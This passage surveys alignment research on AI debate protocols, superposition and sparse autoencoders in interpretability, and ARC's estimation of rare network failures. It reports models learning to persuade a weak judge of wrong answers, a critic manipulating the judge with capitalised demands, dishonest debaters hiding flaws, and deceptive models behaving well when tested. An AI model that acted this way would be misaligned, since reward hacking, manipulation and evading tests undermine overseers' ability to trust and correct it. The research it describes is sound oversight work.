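An argument is ρ-stable if small errors in its parts cannot cause a much larger error in its conclusion. More exactly, if each subclaim has at most an ε probability of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε probability of being wrong, however the errors are correlated.

| Argument | Errors needed to overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| A majority of 99 studies support a drug, and 66 do | 17 | about 4 |
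| A majority of 99 studies support a drug, and 50 do | 1 | 50 |
| A proof has 100 steps, all of them necessary | 1 | 100 |

In the first row, suppose 17 of the 66 favourable studies, chosen at random, are wrong. Each of the 66 has only a 26% chance of being wrong, but the majority is certain to be lost, so the conclusion is about four times as likely to be wrong as any single study. In the second row, one wrong study among the fifty is enough to make the conclusion wrong, so each has only a 2% chance of being wrong.

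The protocol needs stability because Bob may be the dishonest one. Suppose the number is prime and Alice honestly claims that none of the ten ranges contains a factor. Bob can give the number no chance of being prime and each range a 90% chance of containing no factor, as he did when Alice was lying. His first estimate is completely wrong, but he is off by only 0.1 on each range. To compensate, the protocol multiplies the rewards by ρ in every round, so that Alice gains enough when she finally catches him. This works only if a single split cannot shrink Bob's error by more than a factor of ρ.

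This repair is lemma incorporation, as with the polyhedra. One step of the proof is that a large error about a claim leaves a sizeable error about at least one subclaim. This does not hold for arguments that fail because of a single bad step, so the theorem now includes it as a condition. Restricting the theorem to, say, empirical science would have been exception-barring, and would not have explained why the argument from 50 studies fails.

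The first preprint defined the stability condition using the conditional probability of each subclaim given the others, and its main theorem was wrong. Three researchers who later joined as authors found the error and fixed it by using each subclaim's overall probability instead.

If Alice has no stable argument, the protocol rejects her even when she is right. But it does not reward her for lying, so the stability condition limits how useful the protocol is without making it unsafe.

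### Barnes's reply

In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) showed that stable arguments exist when enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth. They acknowledged that they had not settled whether most questions have stable arguments in practice.

In a comment on their post, Barnes praised the mathematics but did not think it should be "a substantial update" on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. One can always avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but the original difficulty was to avoid being fooled without also rejecting honest arguments. Barnes did not think the protocol solved the 2020 examples, and noted that stability rules out any proof that needs all its steps to be correct.

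Barnes saw two grounds for hope. The first is that obfuscated arguments may be rare in practice, either because the recipe often fails or because honest debaters can usually find a compact and stable argument. The honest side in the 2020 debates may have just used poor tactics. The second is that someone may invent a protocol that shows whether the debaters could find a flaw if there were one. Even such a protocol would not fully solve the problem of the diamond in the vault, because a model may contain knowledge for which no human-understandable argument exists.

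Irving agreed with Barnes. He added that later experiments had been too weak to detect the problem, and that his group hoped to run more debates with people and build datasets for it. Jacob Pfau, a colleague, thought the result should change more minds, since many people had not realised that obfuscation could stop honest debaters from winning without helping dishonest ones. Pfau's description of the progress is fair, but a protocol that rejects most good arguments would be of little use, and the theorem does not show how many it would reject.

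### Can a better protocol avoid the condition?

The 2025 paper left open whether stability was necessary. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) largely answers this with a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob then either shows that the argument is too fragile, in which case Alice loses, or picks a subclaim at random for the next round.

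If Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support her claim when most do not, at least 17 of those 66 statements are false, so Bob has about a one in four chance of picking a false one at random. In general, his chance is at least 1/ρ per round, or 1/ρ^d over d rounds. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, about 4,700 debates are enough to catch a lie with 99% probability, whereas checking every branch would mean judging 99⁵, or about 9.5 billion, claims. Bob only has to understand how the argument fits together. Honesty is the best strategy for both debaters on every question, not just on average.

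Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can learn about human judgement only by asking for verdicts, because the number of verdicts must grow roughly as ρ^d. The need for a stability condition is therefore not specific to one proof. Treating mathematics separately, as the 2025 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggests, might avoid it. Debaters would prove mathematical subclaims in a language that a computer can check, and use debate for the rest. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) uses one prover instead of two debaters. According to Li and colleagues, one of its results needs a special case of the same stability condition.

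*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that in a debate about a computation with a million elementary steps, the judge needs to read only about 23 bits. Twenty of them give the location of the step that Bob disputes, and the other three give its result and its two inputs. But this too assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and can always find the mistake.

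Judges also make mistakes. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters that must learn the right answers from the judge's verdicts. The paper gives cases in which a learner makes *d* mistakes with a perfect judge, but a number proportional to *d* × *k* if the judge gets *k* debates wrong. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, the learner's error rate eventually falls to the rate of wrong labels, but in these cases it may never fall that far. The cases show that a few wrong verdicts can cause many more mistakes, but not how often this would happen in practice.

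### Training real debaters

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports the first attempt to train language models on prover-estimator debate, using questions about long texts. The attempt failed. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and the prover's reward was roughly zero or negative. In one sample debate, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and what models can learn through training. But their models had only one to eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the failure may be due more to the models than to the protocol. They did not test obfuscated arguments.

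A simpler kind of debate has had more success. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model on competition mathematics with a weaker model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solution, the model learned to convince it of wrong answers, so rewards rose while accuracy fell. Adding a critic that argued against each solution largely prevented this. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers.

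The critic also learned to manipulate the judge. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words because the critic won almost every debate in early runs without a limit. In a blog post with the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe critiques full of capital letters, in which the critic demanded a verdict against "irrefutable" flaws. The limit solved the immediate problem, but it may prevent a critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

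How much debate helps seems to depend on the judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate beats consultancy, in which a single AI argues its case, only if the judge is capable enough. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate did best, though all four worked less well as the supervised system became stronger.

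The mathematics experiment used only a critique, or a critique and a rebuttal, instead of a long chain of subclaims, so it could not show whether capable models would hide flaws as the human debaters did. Pfau has suggested testing how often stable arguments exist by having two debaters read a textbook proof and argue about whether it uses a particular theorem, while the judge never sees the proof. A dishonest debater could present a different but correct proof, so the honest one would have to argue from what makes a proof natural. Pfau did not know what independent evidence would look like in such a debate.

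## Superposition: a toy network that set a research agenda

Debate tries to draw out what a model knows through arguments, while *mechanistic interpretability* looks for it in the model's internal calculations. The search would be simplest if each neuron stood for one thing, such as a dog's snout in a network that recognises images. Some neurons do, but others are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) describes a neuron in the image network InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

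Polysemantic neurons, which each represent several unrelated things, are a problem for safety work. A researcher who could list everything a network represents could look for the parts involved in deception, for example, and check what they connect to. A list of polysemantic neurons would not allow this.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), by a group mostly from Anthropic, uses a toy network to study one possible explanation, *superposition*. The paper defines a network in superposition as one that represents more *features* than it has dimensions by letting the features overlap. A dimension is one of the numbers in a layer, and a feature is roughly a property of the input, such as "this text is in Hebrew". The paper does not settle on an exact definition of a feature, and a footnote cites Lakatos on how often researchers have to rethink their definitions.

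### Two features in one number

The input to the toy network is a list *x* of feature values. Each value is zero with probability *S* and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses *x* into a shorter list *h* and then tries to recover the original:

*h* = *Wx*

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*) = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*)

*W* is a table of weights, *W*ᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped, and *b* is a list of adjustable constants called biases. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts *W* and *b* to reduce the loss, which is the sum of *I*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ)² over all the features, where *I*ᵢ is the importance of feature *i*. Because the researchers invented the features, they can see exactly how the network stores each one, whereas nobody has a list of the features in a real network.

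In the smallest case, the network has to store two features in a single number. It can use the weights +1 and −1 and no bias, which gives *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂ and the outputs ReLU(*h*) and ReLU(−*h*).

| *x*₁ | *x*₂ | *h* | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8, 0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0, 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3, 0 |

The output is exact when only one feature is active. Without the ReLU, the outputs in the first row would be 0.8 and −0.8. A linear network never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions.

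When both features are active, each output is too low by the smaller of the two values, and the squared errors add up to 1/3 on average. If each feature is active with probability *p*, independently of the other, both are active in a fraction *p*² of cases, so the expected loss is *p*²/3 when both have importance 1. The network could instead use the number for *x*₁ alone and always guess the average for *x*₂, which gives a loss of *p*/3 − *p*²/4. Storing both features is better if *p* is below 4/7 (about 57%). At *p* = 0.05, storing both gives a loss about nineteen times smaller, but if both features are always active, it gives a loss four times larger.

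Importance matters too. If *x*₂ is only a tenth as important as *x*₁, storing both is better only when *p* is below 16%. The best arrangement changes abruptly at this threshold because the two loss curves cross there. Elhage and colleagues found similar sharp changes in their trained networks and compared them to phase changes in physics.

### Five features in two dimensions

With two hidden numbers, one can draw each feature as an arrow in a plane. If five features differ in importance and are usually active, the network represents the two most important with arrows at right angles and drops the other three. When the features are rarely active, it keeps more of them. In one experiment with five equally important features, each active 5% of the time, the arrows pointed to the corners of a regular pentagon.

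Neighbouring arrows in a pentagon are 72° apart. If all the arrows have length 1, a fully active feature adds cos 72°, or 0.31, to the output for each neighbour, and cos 144°, or −0.81, to each of the other two outputs. The ReLU removes the negative values, but the 0.31 remains as an error, which the paper calls *interference*.

A negative bias can cancel this error, but it makes features below full strength come out too weak. With longer arrows and a bias of −0.45, a feature at full strength would come through perfectly, while one at half strength would come out as 0.28 instead of 0.5. The trained networks used a slight negative bias, which left some interference.

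The pentagon is also fragile. When Elhage and colleagues made one of the five features rare enough, the network stopped representing it and arranged the other four as two pairs of opposite directions. Larger networks, with 400 features in 30 dimensions, produced triangles, tetrahedra and other regular shapes. The researchers call some of this structure "too elegant to be true" and suspect that it is partly specific to the toy model.

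### What the toy proved and what it suggested

The toy network proves that a neural network can store more features than it has dimensions, and that ordinary training can find such an arrangement. The paper also shows that networks can calculate with features stored this way. Its examples are networks with 40 neurons, trained to compute the absolute values of 100 rare features. Without superposition, each feature needs two neurons, so 40 neurons could handle only 20 features.

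In some of these networks, many neurons had a large weight for one feature and smaller weights for others. Researchers had reported something similar in language models, where a neuron often seems to have a clear meaning when strongly active and a mixed one when weakly active.

This resemblance suggested that real networks use superposition too. Language also seems to provide suitable features, since most of the people, places and phrases a model represents appear in very little of its training text. But the argument has gaps, because the basic toy has independent features and must recover all of them. A real network's features are often related, and it only has to keep those that help with its task. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". They expected superposition and the mixture of clean and polysemantic neurons to carry over, but were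 much less sure about the geometry.

A polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition either. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three other ways a neuron can become polysemantic. In the simplest, the network has enough dimensions for its features but does not align them with individual neurons. For example, a network with two neurons might represent one feature by making both activations positive and another by making one positive and the other negative. Both neurons then respond to both features, although each feature could have had its own neuron.

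In the basic toy model, rotating the hidden numbers and adjusting the weights to match leaves the behaviour unchanged. No single hidden number has a special role, so the model doesn't really have neurons. To study neurons, the paper uses a second version with a ReLU in the hidden layer.

### Unpacking features with sparse autoencoders

If a real network is in superposition, its features are directions in the space of activations, and there are more of them than neurons. A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, is a second network meant to find these directions. It turns each list of activations into a much longer list of feature values, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the activations from that list. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many features at once.

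The output half of the toy network works much like an SAE when it turns 0.8 into (0.8, 0) and −0.5 into (0, 0.5), except that an SAE has to learn the directions from examples.

Anthropic's 2023 paper applied the method to a small one-layer language model and found features that were much easier to interpret than the neurons, including one for Hebrew. The excitement spread beyond the field, and a popular account, *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, joked that Anthropic claimed to have seen an AI's soul. Anthropic later let the public talk to a version of Claude with an amplified feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. The Cognitive Revolution's *Popular Mechanistic Interpretability* reported that people were already starting to use SAE features to monitor and steer models.

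Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated how much worse a model predicts text when an SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations at a single layer. The model usually did only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Tracing a calculation through several layers would require several SAEs and might make the predictions even worse.

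Tests of practical usefulness in 2025 were also disappointing. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites two papers from that year as evidence that supervised methods, which learn from labelled examples, often outperform SAEs and similar tools. This is a good reason to use supervised methods when labels are available, but it is weak evidence against superposition, since an SAE may fail to find the right directions. Likewise, finding readable SAE features had never proved that the network itself used them.

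The toy has remained influential since these results. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) presents the path from the toy to SAEs as a model of how theory can have practical impact. *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still describes moving beyond single neurons as the field's consensus.

### Interference between weights

Anthropic returned to the toy in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) to study the connections between features. The table *W*ᵀ*W* gives the effective connection from each input feature to each output. Since the network only has to copy its input, each feature should ideally have a connection of 1 to itself and 0 to everything else. In the pentagon, each feature also has connections of 0.31 and −0.81 to other features. These serve no purpose, and the paper calls them *interference weights*.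 Even someone who had found every feature in a language model would find many such connections mixed in with the useful ones.

The note tests two ways of telling useful connections from interference in a network with 100 features and 20 dimensions. One is to delete a connection and see whether the loss rises. The other is to train a second network from a different random start. The useful connections are large in both networks, whereas the interference differs between them.

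Interference weights are not always smaller than useful ones. In a harder toy, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, the network had to reproduce a more complicated set of connections, and the useful and interfering weights overlapped in size, as they seem to in language models. Deleting connections one at a time is also far too slow for a large model, because ten million features have a hundred trillion possible connections between them. Olah and colleagues stress that their results are preliminary, but they think interference weights may be the main obstacle to understanding a whole network rather than its behaviour on one input.

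Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, have since studied the question in a trained one-layer transformer. They score each connection by how strongly it affects the output and whether that effect helps. Liu recommends this kind of intermediate step between a toy and a real system. Mathematical work on the original toy also continues, for instance in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (2026).

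### Back to single neurons

While SAEs were performing poorly, other researchers went back to studying neurons. For each token (a word or part of a word), a transformer keeps a running list of numbers called the *residual stream*. Each layer reads from the stream and adds to it. An active neuron adds its own fixed list of numbers, multiplied by its activation.

Arora and colleagues tested how many neurons Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, needs to make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The parents are" and "The parent is". They kept the most influential neurons and set the rest to their average values. About 200 neurons reproduced the model's choices almost perfectly, which is close to the number of SAE features needed. Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because those comparisons used what a whole layer adds to the stream. Using the neurons' activations instead made the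 necessary set about a hundred times smaller.

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1's uninterpretable neurons. Almost none of the neurons in the network's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with later improvements to the architecture, and 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Versions spanning a 300-fold range of sizes were also readable. The smaller ones used broader concepts, such as one neuron for all kinds of car, and did not combine unrelated things.

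Cammarata also rejects an early example of superposition that he and Chris Olah found in 2019. A car feature in InceptionV1 seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, and they had assumed that later layers recovered it from those neurons. Cammarata now reports that nothing in the network recovers it, and he knows of no other published example.

For language models, the main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, which treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Some jobs look unrelated until one knows how they developed. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one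 job. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to steam engines.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), a companion paper from Goodfire, measured how much the weak activations matter in another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Removing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the parts tested raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Short descriptions of the neurons were enough to distinguish passages where a neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. The paper still accepts that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

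Anthropic published its own evidence in November. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what activates neurons and what they add to the output. Shone and Dunlap read a neuron's contribution with the J-lens, a tool that shows which concepts a model represents in its middle layers (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*). They also switched neurons off and moved their outputs to other layers.

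In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in a version of Llama 3.1 8B is active on both a question about password-cracking software and a question about the Gospels. It contributes "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, though it looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs. Changing a fact usually meant changing many neurons, but these generally represented concepts related to the fact.

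The replies came quickly. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied Goodfire's 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if each neuron has a clear meaning, nobody can follow 286,000 of them by hand for every token. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that interpretability was meant to anticipate problems in unexpected situations, which average results on ordinary text may miss.

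### What the new findings contradict

These findings contradict the 2022 paper's remark that neurons in large language models rarely seem to correspond to clean features, but not the toy's central result, which is about what a network can do. If the Goodfire and Anthropic results hold up, most neurons in these models are much cleaner than the remark suggests, at least when strongly active. People had used the toy to explain messiness that was partly due to older architectures and weaker tools. This is closer to how readers treated the perceptron theorems than to a mistake in the model.

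But the new measurements would miss one form of superposition. In the two-feature toy, the hidden number represents one feature when it is positive and an unrelated feature when it is negative. A measurement that counts positive and negative values separately would give it a perfect score. It would also pass a test for adding two unrelated concepts at once, unless the test also counted suppressing one concept while promoting the other. To rule out this form of superposition, researchers would have to report how often a neuron's positive and negative values represent unrelated features.

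The 2022 paper also anticipated more of the new evidence than its critics acknowledge. It predicted less superposition in *mixture-of-experts* models, which divide their neurons into blocks and use only a few blocks for each token. The model in the Goodfire companion paper is one of these. In two others, inneratom-ai found that much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the model assigns tokens to blocks. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Cammarata found that neurons in ordinary models were about as clean.

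In the toy network too, related features behave differently from independent ones. When two features are always active together and the network has room for only one, it stores a blend of them. This is at least reminiscent of a small image network that has a single neuron for all cars. The basic toy could not have shown this, because its features have nothing in common to generalise over. Independent features were therefore probably unrepresentative for studying which features share a neuron.

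Architecture already looked important before 2026. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* describes a change to how neurons activate. This change raised the share of readily interpretable neurons from 35% to 60%, though it may have hidden other features. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that neurons were a poor guide to AlexNet, another early image network. That finding is compatible with Cammarata's view that the older designs were the problem.

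Superposition may be common in the residual stream even if it is rare in neurons. Linsefors (2026) expects this in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, partly because the stream needs compression more than the neurons do and partly because superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If each neuron represents a single concept, the case for superposition in the stream is stronger. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, all writing to a stream only a few thousand numbers wide, so unless most of them duplicate one another, the stream has to carry far more concepts than it has dimensions. The stream is also the part of a transformer most like the basic toy model, since neither has neurons of its own.

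The case against SAEs as the default tool is stronger than the case against superposition. Neurons are part of the model itself, while an SAE needs extra training and only approximates the model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to decompose whole networks. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, attributes the change mainly to urgent safety work, such as investigating misbehaviour by current models.

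*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) challenges a more basic assumption, that features are directions and a longer arrow means more of the same feature. Hewitt trained a single list of numbers that made a language model perform four different tasks when added to its activations at four different strengths. If length measured only intensity, changing the strength should not change the task. Hewitt acknowledges that treating features as directions often works, but argues that researchers should not rely on it. The objection applies to the toy network and to SAEs, and to some extent to reading a neuron's meaning from the fixed list it adds to the stream.

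Interference between weights would also remain if researchers went back to analysing neurons. If the residual stream is in superposition, two neurons with clear meanings can still have a strong connection that does nothing useful. This is a problem for anyone trying to work out a network's behaviour from its weights instead of running it on samples.

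## Random networks as a first case for predicting rare failures

Since 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which posed the problem of the diamond in the vault, has been trying to work out a network's behaviour from its weights instead of running it on random inputs. ARC wants its estimates of how often a network misbehaves to be at least as accurate as those from sampling with the same amount of computation.

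The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) explains why predicting rare failures would be useful. Suppose developers have a program that classifies each of a network's outputs as catastrophic or not. They could search for the kinds of input that cause catastrophes and train the network to avoid catastrophic outputs. To do this, they need to know how likely a catastrophe is, but random testing gives poor estimates when catastrophes are rare. If one input in a billion causes a catastrophe, a million random tests have a 99.9% chance of finding none.

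Knowing how the network works could help predict rare failures. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if it meets three conditions, each of which holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. It would take about 10¹⁸ random inputs to see one catastrophe, but only about three million to estimate the three probabilities separately.

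The estimate assumes that the three conditions are independent. If a single hidden trigger produces all three, a catastrophe happens once in a million inputs, a trillion times more often than estimated. An explanation of the network therefore has to show whether the conditions have a common cause. An algorithm would use the explanation to calculate the estimate. ARC does not expect people to read the explanation, which could be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself.

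### The matching sampling principle

ARC's *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that, for every type of network, there is an estimating algorithm that does at least as well as random sampling if it is given a suitable explanation of the particular network.

In symbols, let *M* be a network with weights θ. Its input has two parts, a context *c* and a remainder *x*. The estimator *G* receives the weights, an explanation π, the context and an error tolerance ε. A tolerance of ε corresponds to 1/ε² samples, so ε = 0.01 means 10,000 runs of the network. For all weights θ there must be an explanation π, at most a constant factor longer than θ, with which *G* takes no more time than sampling (again up to a constant factor) and satisfies

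E_c[(*G*(θ, π, *c*, ε) − E_x[*M*(*c*, *x*)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x[*M*(*c*, *x*)]].

The left side is the estimator's squared error, averaged over random contexts. The right side is the squared error of sampling.

ARC added the context *c* to fix a flaw in its first version, which asked only for the average output over all inputs. That average is a single number, so the explanation could just contain it. If a network fails on three inputs in a billion, π could be "0.000000003", and *G* could copy it out, meeting the limits on time and error without explaining anything. In the repaired version, one explanation has to work for a randomly chosen context. A 100-bit context can take about 10³⁰ values, far too many for the explanation to list an answer for each. ARC could instead have banned explanations that contain the answer, but people would then have had to argue about what counts as containing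 it.

The principle also requires *G* to be *mechanistic*, a term the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has not managed to define. In the center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Mike Winer's rule of thumb is never to assume that unexamined behaviour resembles behaviour already examined. His example is to estimate the average score of the numbers up to 2³⁰, or about a billion. The scores come from Pólya's conjecture, with +1 for a number that has an even number of prime factors and −1 for one that has an odd number.

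Averaging the scores of 10,000 randomly sampled numbers typically gives an error of about 0.01. A mechanistic estimate starts by assuming that the two scores are equally common and that different numbers' scores are independent, which gives an average of zero. Checking a number then changes only that number's share of the total, one part in 2³⁰. Here even the initial estimate of zero is far more accurate than the sample, because the running total of the scores stays within tens of thousands of zero, and dividing it by about a billion gives an error below 0.0001.

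Such an estimate can also be very bad. If a network outputs 1 on every input but the estimator has no explanation for this, its estimate will still differ from 1 after a hundred checks have all given 1. ARC accepts this because a deceptive model might behave well on every tested input, and sampling would then give false reassurance.

The principle rests on the idea that a large surprise must have a reason. Suppose a simple calculation suggests that a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49%. About 10,000 random samples are enough to detect the difference. ARC argues that so large a gap could not arise by chance over 2¹⁰⁰ inputs. Several parts of the circuit might reuse the same inputs, in which case the explanation can include that fact. Or only the first ten bits might matter, and the circuit might by luck output 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations.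 The explanation then only needs to include the fact that the other 90 bits are irrelevant, because the estimator can check all 1,024 cases.

In the second case, the estimator does only slightly better than sampling when it has time for just 512 checks, which is why ARC aims only to match sampling in general. ARC hopes that an algorithm that never does worse than sampling will do much better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure to exploit. This is plausible but does not follow from the principle.

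### Random half-spaces

ARC began with problems that involve no training. The first was to choose *k* random directions in a space of *n* dimensions and estimate what fraction of all directions lie within 90° of all *k*. Each chosen direction excludes half of the space, so the remaining region is an intersection of *half-spaces*. This region is also the set of inputs that activate all *k* neurons of a one-layer network.

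If the *k* conditions were independent, a fraction 1/2^*k* of the space would remain. This is exact for two directions at right angles, which leave a quarter of the space. Two directions 60° apart leave a third. An estimator therefore has to account for how the directions overlap, without following every combination of them.

ARC's algorithm adds the directions one at a time and approximates the remaining region with a polynomial. At each step it multiplies the polynomial by the new condition, then replaces the result with the best approximation of limited degree, because the polynomial would otherwise soon become unmanageable. In *n* dimensions, the permitted degree *d* is the largest for which *n*^*d* is no more than the number of samples available to the competing method. With 100 dimensions and a million samples, *d* is 3.

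The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026) extends this approach to other problems that involve multiplying many random factors, such as counting the solutions of a random logical formula or estimating the permanent of a random matrix. The permanent is like a determinant without the minus signs. The methods roughly match or beat sampling on half-spaces and formulas, but fall behind it on permanents of matrices of zeros and ones. All these problems are symmetrical enough for ARC to work out in advance which information the algorithm can safely discard.

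### How cumulant propagation works

The next problem involved a network with several layers and random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) consider multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with *n* inputs and *L* hidden layers of *n* neurons each. The inputs are independent random numbers with a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution. The algorithm receives the weights of one network and has to estimate its average output over these inputs.

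It does so by keeping track of *cumulants*, numbers that summarise how random quantities behave. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order ones are variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order are zero for Gaussian quantities, so they measure how far a distribution departs from the bell shape. ARC introduced *cumulant propagation* in 2022, and in outline it works as follows:

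1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs. Each input has average 0 and variance 1, and all the other cumulants are 0.
2. Calculate how the weights change them. If one neuron adds up 0.6*x*₁ + 0.8*x*₂ and another takes only *x*₁, both sums have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.6. This step is exact for the cumulants the algorithm has kept.
3. Calculate the effect of the activation function, here the ReLU. Since negative numbers become zero, the average of each neuron rises from 0 to about 0.40. If the covariance was *r*, it becomes 0.25*r* + 0.080*r*² + 0.007*r*⁴ and so on. For *r* = 0.6, the first two terms give 0.179, and the exact answer is 0.180.
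4. Repeat the second and third steps for each layer, ignoring cumulants above some order *K*, and report the average at the output.

The algorithm never runs the network on an input. Its errors come from cutting off the series in the third step and from ignoring high-order cumulants. Both errors are small if the network is wide and random. Each neuron then adds up many small, nearly unrelated contributions, so its total is close to Gaussian. Two different neurons in the first layer typically have a correlation of about 1/√*n*, or 1/16 at width 256, so the later terms of the series contribute little.

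This reasoning fails when a neuron is paired with itself. The covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance, so *r* is 1 and the later terms do not shrink as the network gets wider. The first term alone gives 0.25, whereas the true variance after the ReLU is 0.34. Wu and colleagues therefore handle repeated neurons separately, and for odd *K* they also track one extra number that summarises the next order. With these two corrections, the mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/*n*^*K*. When they removed the corrections, the error stopped falling as the networks grew wider.

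### The results of May 2026

Sampling needs about 1/ε² runs to reach a mean squared error of ε², and each run takes about *n*² multiplications per layer, so the total time grows as *n*²/ε². Wu and colleagues prove that the time for the best version of their method grows only as *n*/ε². The theorem applies to networks with a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, and only when the required ε² is at most about 1/*n*². They expect to extend it to other activation functions. Their experiments used the ReLU, which the theorem does not cover.

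At width 256 with four hidden layers, the method beat sampling for amounts of compute spanning a factor of ten million. In some cases it reached the same accuracy with less than a hundredth of the operations. With two hidden layers, its advantage was a factor of about 1,000. With eight layers, it did worse than sampling when it included fourth-order cumulants.

To test their method on rare events, Wu and colleagues changed the last activation function to give 1 if a neuron's total exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average output is the probability of exceeding 3. They compared a third-order version of the method with 5,695 random samples, which took a similar number of operations. If the event is much rarer than one in 5,695, sampling usually finds no cases and sometimes finds one, which makes the event look far too common. Its typical error is then larger than if it always guessed zero.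 The new method had a typical error of under 30% for events a hundred times rarer than one in 5,695, or about one in 570,000. It was more accurate than all the alternatives until events were nearly 10,000 times rarer.

This shows that an algorithm can estimate the probability of an event without any examples of it. But each of these events is rare because it is an unusually large total of many small contributions. A trained network could misbehave rarely for other reasons, such as having learned to recognise one specific situation.

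The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* notes that the method often takes longer than sampling in practice, because ARC counted operations and did not optimize the code for speed. Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest the estimates may have become less reliable because the network being trained was no longer random.

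### A public contest

Outsiders have tested depth more than any other limit. In the summer of 2026, ARC and AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine learning contests, invited anyone to estimate the average activations of random networks within a fixed number of operations. Entrants could use any method, but the organisers expected the best methods to avoid sampling.

The first phase, with 32 layers of width 256, did not support this. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. For the second phase, the organisers chose 16 layers of width 1,024 to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive.

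Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error is at most a constant times (*L*/*n*)^*K*. The ratio of depth to width, *L*/*n*, fell from 1/8 in the first phase to 1/64 in the second, the same ratio as in the successful tests with four layers. For a third-order method, this lowers the conjectured bound by a factor of 512. The budget was enough for about 65,000 samples in both phases.

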